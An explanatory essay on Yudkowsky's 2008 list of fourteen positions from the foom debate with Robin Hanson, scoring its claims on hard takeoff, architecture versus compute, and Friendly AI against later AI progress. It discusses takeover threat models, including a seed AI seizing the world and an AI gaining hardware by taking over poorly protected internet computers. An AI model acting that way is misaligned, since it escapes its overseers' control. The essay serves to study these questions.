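# Yudkowsky's "What I Think, If Not Why" (2008): its claims about hard takeoff and Friendly AI, and how they have held up

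## The December 2008 post and the dispute it answered

*What I Think, If Not Why* is a blog post from 11 December 2008 in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, listed fourteen of his positions on AI "without justifying them". They concern what intelligence consists of, how quickly a self-improving AI would gain power, and how its makers could give it good values. Yudkowsky was then a month into a debate with the economist Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared, and he thought Hanson had badly misdescribed him.

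Hanson taught at George Mason University and had earlier spent nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2013 the institute published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, with a selection of the two men's comments under each post.

### A month of argument

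In a post of 1 December, Yudkowsky defined a hard takeoff, which the debate called "foom", as a fast, local rise in an AI's ability. "Fast" meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", and "local" meant that one project or system would pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Recursive self-improvement would drive the rise, as the AI improved its own design and each improvement helped it find the next. The resulting AI would be far smarter than anything else around and could soon produce technology that humans would need decades to develop. Yudkowsky observed that most critics attacked the speed, whereas Hanson attacked the locality. Hanson thought it worth watching for a jump in world economic growth to a hundred or a thousand times the present rate, but he doubted that a single AI would leave everybody else behind.

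They agreed on much else. Hanson wrote on 18 November that both thought machine intelligence more likely than not within a century, and that both thought some people should already be working on how to make it friendly. They differed modestly over the route. Hanson leaned towards whole-brain emulation, a scanned human brain running as software (an "em"), and Yudkowsky towards AI that people design directly. They differed far more over the chance that one hand-built AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put this below 1% and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10%. In the reply that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Yudkowsky credited the idea of an intelligence explosion to I. J. Good and did not comment on the number.

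Hanson opened with the historical case of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who in 1962 proposed computer tools that would help his team build better computer tools. In 1968 he showed a thousand professionals a working system with a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If tools that improve tools let a small group race ahead, Engelbart's group looked ideally placed to do it, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually build up across a large community. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's better tools did not speed up his toolmaking enough to drive the next round of improvement. Engelbart would have failed on either account, so his case does not show which of them was right.

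By 7 December Hanson was calling locality "the real sticking point", and he had traced it to the difference between architecture, the general design by which a mind learns, and content, the knowledge and skill it has accumulated. If AIs improve mainly by gathering content, and developers share that content through common standards, the whole AI industry may grow very fast with nobody far ahead. A local foom would need a rapid run of architectural discoveries. Hanson estimated that twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would together multiply it by about a million, and he judged even that "nowhere near enough".

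Meanwhile the two kept talking past each other about Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay that way as it changes itself. (An "unFriendly" AI is any AI without such goals; it need not be hostile.) On 16 November Hanson used "unfriendly" to describe an innovation that lets one competitor dominate the others, and Yudkowsky questioned whether Hanson knew his positions at all. On 29 November Hanson warned against "total tech wars", in which each side expects its rivals to seek total victory, refuses to cooperate, and so brings the war about. Yudkowsky challenged him to find a phrase that inflammatory in anything he had written. As late as 5 December Hanson said he was unsure whether Yudkowsky's main worry was that the winners of a race to build AI would mistreat the losers or that the AI would turn on its makers. Yudkowsky replied that it was the second,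 "without the tiniest trace of hesitation".

### Hanson's two visions

Hanson's "Two Visions Of Heritage", posted on 9 December, provoked the list. Hanson began with the innovations the present has inherited in cells and bodies, in human minds, and in the habits of hunting, farming and industrial economies. He described most of this inheritance as modular content that competing parties added bit by bit, and that carries values as well as beliefs. Architectures also change occasionally. Because older layers of the inheritance grow more slowly, people switch to newer ones when they can. Farming replaced hunting in this way, and ems might replace biological brains within a century. AIs could come later, once somebody moves the content of minds into new architectures.

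On this view, nobody designs the future, and values keep changing as the inheritance grows. People alive today can do well in that future without controlling it. Its inhabitants would keep some property rights simply to keep peace among themselves, and even unproductive "ancients" would have plenty to live on with a tiny share of such a vast economy.

Hanson's position is strong because it assumes so little that is new. In "Shared AI Wins", three days before, he had also argued that AI should follow the usual pattern, in which new technologies start with incompatible designs and then settle on standards. After that, loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that pool their improvements. Yudkowsky had pointed out that the AI systems of 2008 could hardly exchange knowledge, which Hanson blamed on researchers who cared more about writing papers than about making real systems. Yudkowsky's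 best reply, on 8 December, was that Hanson filled his models with black boxes that behave like humans but cost less. A mind that its owners can enlarge, speed up and redesign may not fit a pattern that Hanson drew from human economies.

Hanson then told Yudkowsky's story as he understood it. A team of geniuses in mind design, probably already alive, builds a "seed AI" that suddenly grows, with little outside help, until it takes over the world as an unrivalled power, "a God to rule us all". The AI reinvents everything using its architecture and raw data, so it needs little of the rest of the human inheritance, and whatever survives does so because the team told the AI to love it. If the team was unwise, the universe becomes a random horror. Hanson called this a "grand inspiring saga" and his own version a "dry account". Yudkowsky took the contrast as an accusation of bias, implying that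 he believed the story because it was dramatic.

Yudkowsky commented that he didn't think the portrait "represents my views even poorly". He also pressed Hanson on changing values, asking why you would expect the future to contain much that you value if hardly anyone in it shares your values. Hanson gave the example of ems who are only mildly upset at death because many recent copies of them live on, which did not seem terrible to him. He added that he was describing the universe "as it is", not as he wanted it. He also promised to correct any errors Yudkowsky pointed out, and Yudkowsky posted the list two days later.

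### The fourteen points

Yudkowsky wrote that making a bare list went against his grain and felt like "sticking my neck out over a cliff". He made one anyway because he thought the two men could not usefully argue about his reasons until they had his positions straight. In the table, a "checkable" claim is one that events or working systems can count for or against. A "conditional" claim is about what follows if a foom happens, and an "intent" claim is about what Yudkowsky, or builders he approves of, would try to do.

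| Point | Position, much shortened | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A well-designed mind needs less data and computation than a human | Checkable |
| 2 | Past a certain point an AI can improve itself, and its ability leaps | Checkable in part |
| 3 | The leap is fast if it happens at all, though two years would do | Conditional |
| 4 | By default the result is an unFriendly AI whose values drift, then freeze | Conditional |
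| 5 | The desired result is an AI with values guaranteed to last | Conditional |
| 6 | The "good guys" do not program in their favourite causes | Intent |
| 7 | Nor do they program in their personal values | Intent |
| 8 | The values come from what humanity would endorse on reflection | Intent |
| 9 | Yudkowsky would like a superintelligence that fades away, but may not program that in | Intent |
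| 10 | Such an outcome is no "God to rule over us all" | Conditional |
| 11 | Friendly AI is hard, and testing cannot guarantee an AI's values | Checkable in part |
| 12 | Careful researchers know that one misstep could be fatal | Intent (a standard) |
| 13 | Intelligence is the ability to learn, not a stock of knowledge | Checkable in part |
| 14 | Intelligence is mostly architecture, and architecture mostly deep insight | Checkable |

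Points 1, 13 and 14 are about intelligence itself. In point 1, Yudkowsky corrects the portrait by saying that the AI does need data, but that a few programmer-teachers and later a "huge pool of e-data" would supply enough. The qualifier "well-designed" makes the claim hard to refute, since a defender can always say that a system needing more data is badly designed. Point 13 is aimed at Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, which Hanson had defended on 1 December. The point can be wrong only if it is read as a forecast that hand-entered facts will not add up to a capable AI, rather than as a definition of intelligence. Point 14 is the boldest of the three, and Yudkowsky admitted that he had hardly discussed it on the blog. His example of a deep insight was the Bayes net, a way of representing which things influence which, and with what probability.

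Only points 2 and 3 on the post's list concern takeoff. Yudkowsky claimed that an AI becomes able to improve itself strongly and sustainably, or "foom", at or before the stage where it could write its own textbooks on AI theory, and that it then climbs to near the limits of the hardware it already has. Of the claims on the list, this one comes closest to being testable, because it sets an upper bound on the ability an AI needs before a foom can start. An AI that could write such a textbook but then improved only gradually would count against him.

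Yudkowsky did not say outright in either point that the foom would be local, although Hanson had named locality as the point of disagreement four days earlier. He said so only in the comments, after Hanson remarked that if a two-year foom became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky replied that "we're still talking about a local foom", and that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of.

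The remaining nine points concern Friendly AI and the people who would build it. In the default case (point 4), researchers with shallow insight produce an AI that modifies itself haphazardly. The changes make it more capable on balance, but some may also shift its goals, which Yudkowsky called value drift. Eventually the AI becomes clever enough to preserve its goals through further changes, and they stay as the drift left them. In the desired case (point 5), the builders can guarantee the goals through a billion successive self-modifications, though they can guarantee only what the AI looks for when it chooses an action and not the action's results.

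Points 6 to 8 answer the charge that the makers would tell the AI to love whatever they love. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act on the considered wishes of the whole species, where those wishes agree, an idea he had named Coherent Extrapolated Volition in 2004. He thought it unfair to call this a declaration of total war on everyone else. Hanson replied that many people would still see it as an act of war. Points 9 and 10 address the idea of the AI as a "God". Yudkowsky pictured a superintelligence that would set up better rules, recede into the background and finally vanish, though he considered himself "barred" from building in that preference. He argued that if this counts as a God ruling over people, so does the fact that humans now age and die. Nobody can know whether these intentions would hold up in practice unless somebody builds such an AI.

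In point 11, Yudkowsky held that English sentences like "make people happy" cannot describe a Friendly AI's values, and that testing cannot guarantee that an AI has acquired the right ones. These claims are easier to examine now, at least on weaker systems. Point 12 is a standard for judging researchers, by which good intentions count for little because they are "cheap".

Yudkowsky disputed only half of Hanson's portrait. He disagreed about what the AI would value and who would choose those values, but not about whether one project might build one AI more powerful than everything else, which was the part Hanson found least believable. The list also reflects that week's quarrel, with nine points on Friendly AI and only two on takeoff, though takeoff was the debate's main theme. LessWrong Wiki's *Less Wrong/2008 Articles/Summaries* describes the whole post as a summary of his thinking on Friendly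 AI.

*What I Think, If Not Why* opens with the words "Reply to: Two Visions of Heritage", and Yudkowsky wrote it to correct that post's portrait of his views. Its place in the 2013 book can make it look like a considered verdict on the debate. The editors put it in a part called "Conclusion", after Hanson's "What Core Argument?", in which he found little case for a foom, and before "Not Taking Over the World", in which Yudkowsky asked what Hanson would do with unlimited power. The two men were still arguing the matter in person in June 2011.

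The list contains no arrival date and no probability. Yudkowsky had explained on 18 November that for events without precedent he trusted only "loose, qualitative conclusions", and only when the support for them was lopsided. He would say that progress should speed up, but not by how much. The list is hard to score because so much of it depends on words like "likely", "mostly" and "default". In a comment on Yudkowsky's post about Ray Kurzweil's failed predictions, Hanson had said that scoring requires a probability for each item and someone else's forecast of the same things. Hanson's view can serve as the rival forecast. The only probability available is his guess of "over 10%", which Yudkowsky did not put on his list.

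## Architecture, data and computing power: how retrospectives score the two men

AI research since 2008 bears on all three of the list's claims about intelligence itself. In point 1, Yudkowsky expects a well-designed mind to do more than a human with less sensory data and fewer computing operations. In point 13, he ranks the ability to learn above stored facts, and he says older AI work was poorly focused because people find it easier to recite what they know than to notice how they learn. In point 14, he holds that intelligence is "mostly about architecture" and architecture mostly about deep insights, but he counts some knowledge as architecture too, such as knowing to look for causes in one's surroundings. His model case is the Bayes net, a small piece of mathematics that a system can use to reason about causes in any subject.

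Hanson wrote in a 2011 post, which he and Yudkowsky reprint, that AI successes come when hardware gets cheap enough to apply old methods "more vigorously", and that new architecture deserved only a little credit for recent successes. He expected superintelligences to owe their abilities mainly to vast accumulated content and computing resources.

### 1a3orn's scorecard

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn (2023) tried to score the two views in detail. 1a3orn used only the debate book, to avoid picking convenient quotations, and considered only claims on which the following fifteen years had brought strong evidence. 1a3orn credited each claim to the man whose view would have left a believer less surprised by events. This test doesn't require probabilities, but the scorer has to judge what a believer in 2008 would have expected, and many of the objections in the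 comments are about that judgment.

| Claim, worded so that Yudkowsky affirms it | 1a3orn's call |
|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising route to AI | Yudkowsky |
| Hand-built AI will come before brain emulations | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| AIs will not easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson |
| Improvements to one AI project will not help others much | Hanson |
| Algorithms matter far more than compute | Hanson |
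| Human knowledge matters little beside the right architecture | Too unclear to call |
| Simple architectures will generalise widely | Unclear, and Yudkowsky probably never claimed it |
| A few insights separate AI from human level | Leans to Hanson |

Overall, 1a3orn put Hanson slightly ahead, but allowed that other weightings could give anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson. A tie would require giving Cyc a lot of weight. 1a3orn thought the claim about compute, the amount of computation used to train or run an AI, was the more important of the two.

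### Stored facts and emulated brains

Yudkowsky's clearest win over Hanson is on Cyc. Hanson had taken up Lenat's view that AIs learn slowly because they know so little, and he expected serious AI projects to import the facts that Cyc's staff had entered. Yudkowsky proposed testing a system by replacing every English name in it with a random label and seeing what it can still do. The chess program Deep Blue would play exactly as before, but he thought Cyc would keep little beyond some counting and simple logic.

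By 2023 Cyc's owners advertised 25 million axioms and still had customers, some of whom presumably valued conclusions they could audit. But the developers of large language models, neural networks that learn to predict text, had no use for those axioms. Hanson had already acknowledged in 2011 that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong content or format.

The win supports point 13 only in part. Cyc's failure is evidence against entering facts by hand, but it doesn't settle how much facts matter. Language models store an enormous number of facts, and a model trained on a wide range of text can learn a new task from a few examples. This is close to Lenat's idea that knowing more makes learning faster.

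1a3orn gave Yudkowsky only a little credit on emulations, because both men had been so unsure when machine intelligence would arrive. Scott Alexander, a blogger who had read the debate as it happened, gave the point more weight in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). He judged that machine learning had outpaced brain uploading by so much that Hanson's position was probably less relevant than in 2008. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had taken over the case for gradual change. Alexander's judgment seems too harsh on Hanson's other arguments. Hanson had applied his points about shared standards and accumulated content to hand-built AI as well as to emulations, and they do not depend on brain scanning.

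### Sharing between systems

Yudkowsky doubted that AIs could trade what they had learned, and not only because the designs of 2008 were incompatible. He argued that even two AIs with the same design would each form their own concept on first seeing an apple and build further thoughts on it, so their thoughts would in effect be in different languages. He expected the problem to get worse as AIs became more sophisticated before it got better. Hanson expected designs to converge and sharing to become easy.

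Designs did converge, and by 2023 most leading systems were transformers, a type of neural network. 1a3orn judged Hanson right on both claims about sharing. Developers routinely reuse one network's learned internal representations for other tasks, or adapt a language model to handle images. They can merge two differently tuned versions of an image generator by averaging their weights, the numbers set during training. Improvements to the transformer help with speech and images as well as text. Yudkowsky had written that self-improvements would "definitely stay put" if AI projects kept their incompatible designs, but that condition did not hold.

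Two readers of the review would still have scored the claim about exchanging knowledge in Yudkowsky's favor. One wrote that developers mostly train each new system afresh and reuse nothing, which is expected on Yudkowsky's view and surprising on Hanson's. The other thought that two language models have no real way to learn from each other except by training on each other's output. Averaging weights works for some language models, but apparently only when they share a starting point and early training.

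Each side seems right about something different. Nobody can simply move a body of knowledge from one lab's model into another's, although Hanson's talk of modular content suggests they could. But rivals can still catch up, because they use the same basic design, read the same papers and can train on text from a stronger model, as hobbyists were already doing in 2023 with the output of OpenAI's GPT-4. Whether one project could leave all the others behind depends on that kind of catching up, so Hanson's view still holds up better on that question.

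### Computing power

Yudkowsky did worst on compute. During the debate he estimated that a mind about as smart as a human could probably run on a 2008 desktop computer, or maybe even a 1996 one, and that a superintelligent designer could manage with much less computing power. He later wrote that he expected returns on algorithms to dominate during an intelligence explosion. He also rejected forecasts of AI based on the brain's computing power.

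1a3orn starts the history that followed with AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. Writing its code for graphics chips made it possible to train a far larger network in about a week. From then until 2020, the compute used in machine-learning training runs doubled every six months, and better performance nearly always depended on that growth.

One reader objected that if the chips of 2023 were sent back to 2008, researchers would need many years to invent the methods that use them well, whereas if they received the paper that introduced the transformer, they would quickly get a long way on the machines they had. On this view, the real shortage was of ideas and researchers' time. 1a3orn replied that AlexNet's main ingredients were all old, and asked for an example of something important that had worked without large compute. The thought experiment counts somewhat against Hanson, who gave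 new architecture so little credit. It helps Yudkowsky's case less, because the reader also assumes that the researchers of 2008 would wire graphics chips together into a supercomputer.

Another reader pointed out that a laptop can run a decent language model once somebody has trained it, so thinking may take little computing power even if finding the right program takes a lot. 1a3orn answered that models small enough to run on a laptop were much worse than the big ones and could not go on learning, which is the ability that matters most under the definition in point 13.

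The build-up of hardware has continued. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. It is less certain how much of AI's progress came from better algorithms. Hanson wrote in March 2023, in a post that Arjun Panickssery reprints in *Our Future*, that gains from computer algorithms in general had been close to gains from hardware. If AI follows that pattern, both men misjudged how much each contributed. Yudkowsky's error still looks larger, because researchers find better algorithms largely by training models with them, which also takes hardware.

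### Human knowledge and simple designs

Yudkowsky has twice claimed that events since the debate favour him on architecture. In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI lab, presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go only by playing against itself. It used one neural network where earlier versions had used two, and it reached superhuman strength after three days. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that the program played better after discarding centuries of human Go knowledge, although on Hanson's view such knowledge should be a barrier to rapid gains. He also argued that a single lab had pulled ahead without needing specialised parts from a wider industry, and that Go programs had gone from posing no threat to professionals to far surpassing them in two years, without any self-improvement. He added that he would have lost money betting against that speed,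 because the outcome was further from Hanson's position than his own position was.

Hanson replied that computers have long had simple, general tools that beat humans at particular tasks, such as sorting a list, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. In *How Different AGI Software*, a longer response to an earlier claim about Go, he had argued that one team's secret innovation can put a single product far ahead, but that a human-level AI would need a range of abilities more like a nation's, and nations grow steadily because they combine a great many innovations. He asked the other side to assemble a dataset of software projects and show him a class of AI programs with unusually broad and sudden gains. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he still held that very uneven advances, broadly useful advances and long-kept secrets are each rare.

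Go can also be simulated perfectly and scored exactly. AlphaGo Zero could therefore make its own data by playing millions of games, far more than any human could play in a lifetime. This supports point 14, since a good learning method replaced human content, but it does not support point 1, which predicts a mind that needs less data than people do.

Some later systems went back to using human data. DeepMind's player for the video game StarCraft II, in which each side sees only part of the map, needed to learn from human games first. 1a3orn says the same of OpenAI's player for Dota 2, but OpenAI trained that one by self-play from scratch. Language models matter far more to this question, because their developers train them on a significant fraction of everything people have written. In the paper on Google's PaLM 2 model, 1a3orn counted 18 authors listed under data, more than under architecture.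 1a3orn left the question open in 2023, unsure whether future general AI would owe more to GPT-4 or to AlphaGo Zero. The leading systems of 2026 grew out of language models, so the point now leans towards Hanson, as one commenter already thought it did.

However, training has since moved some way back towards AlphaGo Zero's method. After a model has learned from human text, developers set it problems in mathematics or programming, have a program check the answers, and reinforce whatever led to correct ones. This trial and error needs much less human writing, but it starts from a model already trained on human text, so it hardly shows that architecture can do without human content.

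Yudkowsky's other claim concerns GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. In a later discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he said that Hanson had expected AIs to need training in many separate domains, and so "did not think something like GPT-3 should exist". He recalled arguing against Hanson that people design cars without having a "Car Design Cortex", and said that GPT-3 was simpler in design and generalised more than even he had argued. 1a3orn searched the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find the argument. The nearest thing was a claim that an AI with human-level skill at biology research would also be able to learn many other jobs, which is about how widely an AI's abilities generalise and doesn't address how simple its design is.

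Even so, a commenter on the review pointed out that Hanson's enthusiasm for Cyc suggests GPT-3 would have surprised him. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, commented under Yudkowsky's AlphaGo Zero post that much the same argument applies to GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which a standard transformer "plus tons of compute" beat more specialised algorithms. The role of compute in those results supports Hanson's side, though.

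In *Foom update* (2022), also in *Our Future*, Hanson accepted that the new systems did an impressively wide range of tasks with fairly simple designs. He also accepted that they suggested "a substantial influence of architecture on system performance", though perhaps no more than in earlier AI. But he conceded nothing on foom, writing that the systems did essentially no self-improvement and that the best of them were not much better than the second and third best. He also didn't think they revealed much about whether ems or advanced AI would come first. Four more years of progress in hand-built AI have made that judgment hard to defend.

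Their predictions about the number of insights needed are harder to score. Yudkowsky guessed that about ten, or perhaps only one or two important ones, separated the AI of the time from superhuman AI, while Hanson expected a few large insights among a great many small ones. 1a3orn leaned towards Hanson, citing a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. A commenter answered that the transformer was one very simple idea, and that GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 mainly in compute, plus engineering tricks that later systems would do without. Who is right depends on whether engineering counts as insight, which the debate never settled. Another reader suggested that a prediction may have been no better than astrology if people still dispute how it turned out after its time has passed.

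### Two readings of point 1

Point 1 may mean only that minds far more efficient than human ones are possible. *Computing overhang*, a reference page on LessWrong, gives the usual argument. Evolution produced the brain without insight or plan, so the brain's algorithms are very unlikely to be the most efficient ones for AI, and better algorithms could get much more out of existing computers. Hanson agreed in 2008 that evolution had left substantial improvements to find, but he denied that anyone could infer from this how easy they are to find. Yudkowsky thought that an AI could go well past humans just by correcting visible flaws, and he estimated the gain in the thinking behind science at a thousandfold or more. Hanson answered that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy with no idea how to make a car.

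*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* challenges the premise that the brain is inefficient hardware. One reply was that an AI could use the whole output of a power station. That may be a good reason to worry about AI, but it abandons point 1, since a mind that wins by using more power isn't an efficient one. No working system settles the matter. People learn a language from far fewer words than a language model needs, so current methods clearly waste data, but that is no evidence that any mind could do better than people.

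Point 1 can also be read as a forecast that the first powerful AIs would need little data and little compute, and that forecast has fared badly. Developers have used much of the world's writing and enormous numbers of specialised chips, rather than a few programmer-teachers and a desktop. Yudkowsky did mention a "huge pool of e-data", which fits the text of the internet, but he meant it for a mind that would need less data than a human. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes still argues that a different kind of AI could take off on little compute. In the discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky attributes the heavy use of compute to the "cognitive limitations of the researchers" rather than to a basic fact about computer science. Even if he is right, anyone forecasting the first powerful AIs in 2008 had to allow for the limitations of the people who would build them.

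## Hard takeoff and recursive self-improvement

Yudkowsky's claims about takeoff could still be right despite his mistakes about compute. Points 2 and 3 are about how an AI would improve itself once it existed, and an AI that took an enormous data centre to build might still improve itself quickly.

### The threshold

Yudkowsky had set out the mechanism in two essays at the start of December 2008, both reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky. He argued that natural selection built human brains and human brains built science, but nobody has used science to rebuild the brain. An AI could redesign itself. Suppose it stores and retrieves memories with some algorithm, and its programmers ask it to write a better one. It can install the new algorithm in itself and take on the next task with a slightly better mind.

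Whether recursive self-improvement continues depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Yudkowsky compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron sets off slightly more or slightly less than one further neutron. At 1.0006 per generation, the reaction is about 400 times stronger after ten thousand generations; at 0.9994, it has almost died out. In self-modifying programs, improvement had so far died out. An optimising compiler, which rewrites programs to run faster, can speed itself up once, by perhaps 50%, but cannot then improve itself further. Eurisko, an earlier program of Lenat's, improved some of its own rules of thumb and then stopped making progress. Yudkowsky expected programmers to do nearly all the work on an AI until its own improvements were large enough to lead to more.

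Yudkowsky didn't claim to know at what level of ability this would happen, and the textbook-writing mind of point 2 is only an upper limit. His example in the essay of 2 December was rewriting *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard university textbook. An AI with that much understanding could rework every step of its own design. It might also get more hardware by renting computers or taking over badly protected ones on the internet. Yudkowsky thought that this extra hardware could push a slowly improving AI over the threshold.

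He also argued that self-improvement should either "flatline or FOOM". A gentle rise would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, which he called the "soft-takeoff keyhole". His evidence was that natural selection, working blindly at a steady strength, had improved brains at a constant or rising pace up to the human level. He saw no reason for an intelligent designer to hit diminishing returns at that point.

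In simple models, the keyhole looks wider than that. Suppose an AI's ability, y, grows at a rate of y^p. If p is above 1, ability reaches infinity in a finite time, and if p is exactly 1, it grows exponentially. But if p is between 0 and 1, ability keeps rising forever by a shrinking percentage, so it neither flatlines nor explodes. Yudkowsky doubted that equations like these could describe a real self-improving AI, and a rise with diminishing returns might still look fast to people if machines ran through it quickly enough. Still, he needed some argument that p is above 1, and the history of brains supports that only indirectly.

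Hanson thought the mathematics left out too much. In a real economy, he argued, dozens of things grow together and speed each other up, yet the total usually grows exponentially, with rare jumps to a faster rate. A foom would require one feedback loop to be much stronger than everything that holds it back. In a 2010 post he compared minds to cities. New York's land is worth trillions of dollars because of how people have organised the city, but he argued that no theorist could design a vastly better city from a single insight, because most of what makes a city work is getting many details right.

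### How fast is "fast"?

In point 3, Yudkowsky measured time in serial operations, the steps a processor takes one after another. A 2 GHz processor takes two billion a second, or about 1.2 × 10^15 in a week and 6 × 10^18 in a century, which Yudkowsky rounded up to 10^19. A neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, so it would need about 380,000 years to fire as many times as the processor steps in a week. A century is only about 5,000 times as long as a week, and Yudkowsky called the whole range "a narrow window", though the difference seems enormous to people. Nothing about computers makes it likely that an AI would grow at a pace humans find comfortable, over a few years or decades.

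This is a good argument against assuming a human pace, but it doesn't show that a takeoff would be fast, because nobody knows how many steps it would need in sequence. If it needed 10^20, a 2 GHz processor would take about 1,600 years. Someone with no idea of the number might spread their probability evenly over the powers of ten from 10^10 to 10^25. They would then give about a third of it to less than a week, a quarter to between a week and a century, and two-fifths to more than a century. An AI may also have to wait for experiments, training runs or new chips, and a faster processor doesn't shorten all of those waits.

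Hanson's "What Core Argument?", posted the day before the list, disputes both the size and the speed of the predicted rise in AI capability. He took Yudkowsky to mean that one AI could go from unimportant to able to take over the world in about a week, and he guessed that its capability, measured by something like economic output, would have to grow by over twenty orders of magnitude. The world contains nearly ten billion people, so an AI that could overpower all of them would be about ten orders of magnitude more capable than one human, and it would start out far below one human. Twenty orders of magnitude is about 66 doublings, or one every two and a half hours over a week. Hanson pointed out that hardly any AI researchers or growth economists would predict anything like it.

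Yudkowsky replied that twenty orders of magnitude in a week "doesn't sound right", except perhaps at the very end. He expected programmers to spend some years pushing the AI to the critical point. It would then improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology (manufacturing at the scale of molecules), and by more afterwards. The table gives the doubling time each increase would require, assuming steady growth.

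| Length of the rise | Serial steps at 2 GHz | Two orders (100-fold) | Six orders (a millionfold) | Twenty orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1.2 × 10^15 | 25 hours | 8 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Two years | 1.3 × 10^17 | 16 weeks | 5 weeks | 11 days |
| A century | 6 × 10^18 | 15 years | 5 years | 18 months |

The answer makes Hanson's number much less persuasive. But the table also shows that Yudkowsky left himself a lot of room. His 1 December definition of hard takeoff allowed weeks at most. Ten days later, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, he wrote that a takeoff lasting two years would "still carry the weight of the argument". A hundredfold improvement over two years is very different from an AI in a basement suddenly taking over the world. Anyone who judges him by the 1 December definition will probably find today's AI progress far too slow, but it is at least in the right range for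 the two-year version.

A longer foom is also harder to hide, though Yudkowsky had told Hanson that a project could stay secure for two years. One commenter added that an AI on a steep curve would look unimpressive for most of the climb. This is true of the largest improvements. If an AI improves a millionfold at a steady exponential rate, it has reached only a thousandth of its final level halfway through. Another commenter made the more damaging objection that a slow foom gives a second AI elsewhere time to start its own, which good security would not prevent.

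By 2021 Yudkowsky had much less faith in secrecy. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a transcript of an online chat from that September, he said that if 150 people at a company know an idea, some will let it slip over a beer. He also said that spies would copy the code itself once the stakes became obvious. He estimated that a second group would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) three months to two years after the first.

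### Is AI improving AI?

AI systems now help build their successors, but they do too modest a share of the work to create a runaway loop. If AI did a quarter of the research instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about a third faster. If AI did 90%, research would go ten times as fast, and at 99%, a hundred times. A steadily rising share could therefore produce a late and rather sudden acceleration, unless the last few percent are the hardest to automate or the work has to wait for computers anyway.

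Measures of how much AI already speeds people up are poor. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, cites self-reported gains of around fourfold from the AI company Anthropic's document on its Mythos Preview model and around twofold from METR's own work, and notes that both reports come with strong cautions. The direction of the effect is clearer than its size. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the models of early 2025 slowed experienced open-source programmers down, but more recent ones materially speed up software developers. METR also thinks it plausible that AI agents can solve many "textbook" or "toy" problems in training AI without being able to improve the highly optimised algorithms that leading labs use. If so, an AI might be able to do everything in Yudkowsky's textbook and still make little progress in improving its own design.

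AI progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several curves to past results on four measures of capability and checks which curve best predicts results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures show strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd prefers to watch METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent can complete, because it covers the coding and research skills needed for a feedback loop. Todd writes that many people expect the time horizon to grow ever faster, since an AI that can plan and correct itself over several weeks should soon manage several months.

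The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, put the growth of that horizon at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year is a hundredfold in two years, the slowest pace that fits Yudkowsky's reply to Hanson. But the two numbers measure different things, since an AI that can work on a task a hundred times as long does not have a hundred times the economic output. The post attributes the speed-up to developers' rapid expansion of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), without invoking self-improvement. The author expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable part of developers' spending on compute.

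Point 2 is right only if the gains come from the AI's own work and continue on roughly the same hardware. None of these measurements separates the AI's contribution from everything else the labs have been doing.

### Who would be ahead?

A local takeoff needs one project to pull far ahead. Hanson saw no sign of that in 2022, when the best systems were little better than their nearest rivals. Even Yudkowsky estimated in the 2021 chat that the next group would be within two years of the first.

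A small gap between labs fits Hanson's picture of an industry that shares its methods, which 1a3orn had already counted in his favour. It isn't decisive, because the lead in ability matters more than the lead in time, and it depends on how fast the leader is improving. If ability rises a hundredfold over two years at a steady exponential rate, a lab three months ahead is only about 1.8 times as capable as its rival. If it rises a millionfold, the lab is about 5.6 times as capable. But if the whole rise takes a week, the leader finishes about twelve weeks before its rival begins.

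So Yudkowsky's two claims are in tension. The two-year foom is easier to believe than the one-week foom, which nothing so far has resembled. But if developers are only a few months apart, a two-year foom would probably happen in several places at once, while a one-week foom would be local almost regardless of what rivals were doing. The leader could also lengthen its lead by not releasing its best system, since followers learn a lot from models they can use.

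### Takeoff without self-improvement

Yudkowsky has changed his mind about part of this since 2008. In the 2021 chat, he again claimed that simple, general systems supported his position over Hanson's, and he was struck by how quickly they improved with more compute. But he could now imagine developers scaling a system up to "interesting human+ levels" without recursive self-improvement, and the world staying at that stage for a while before any foom.

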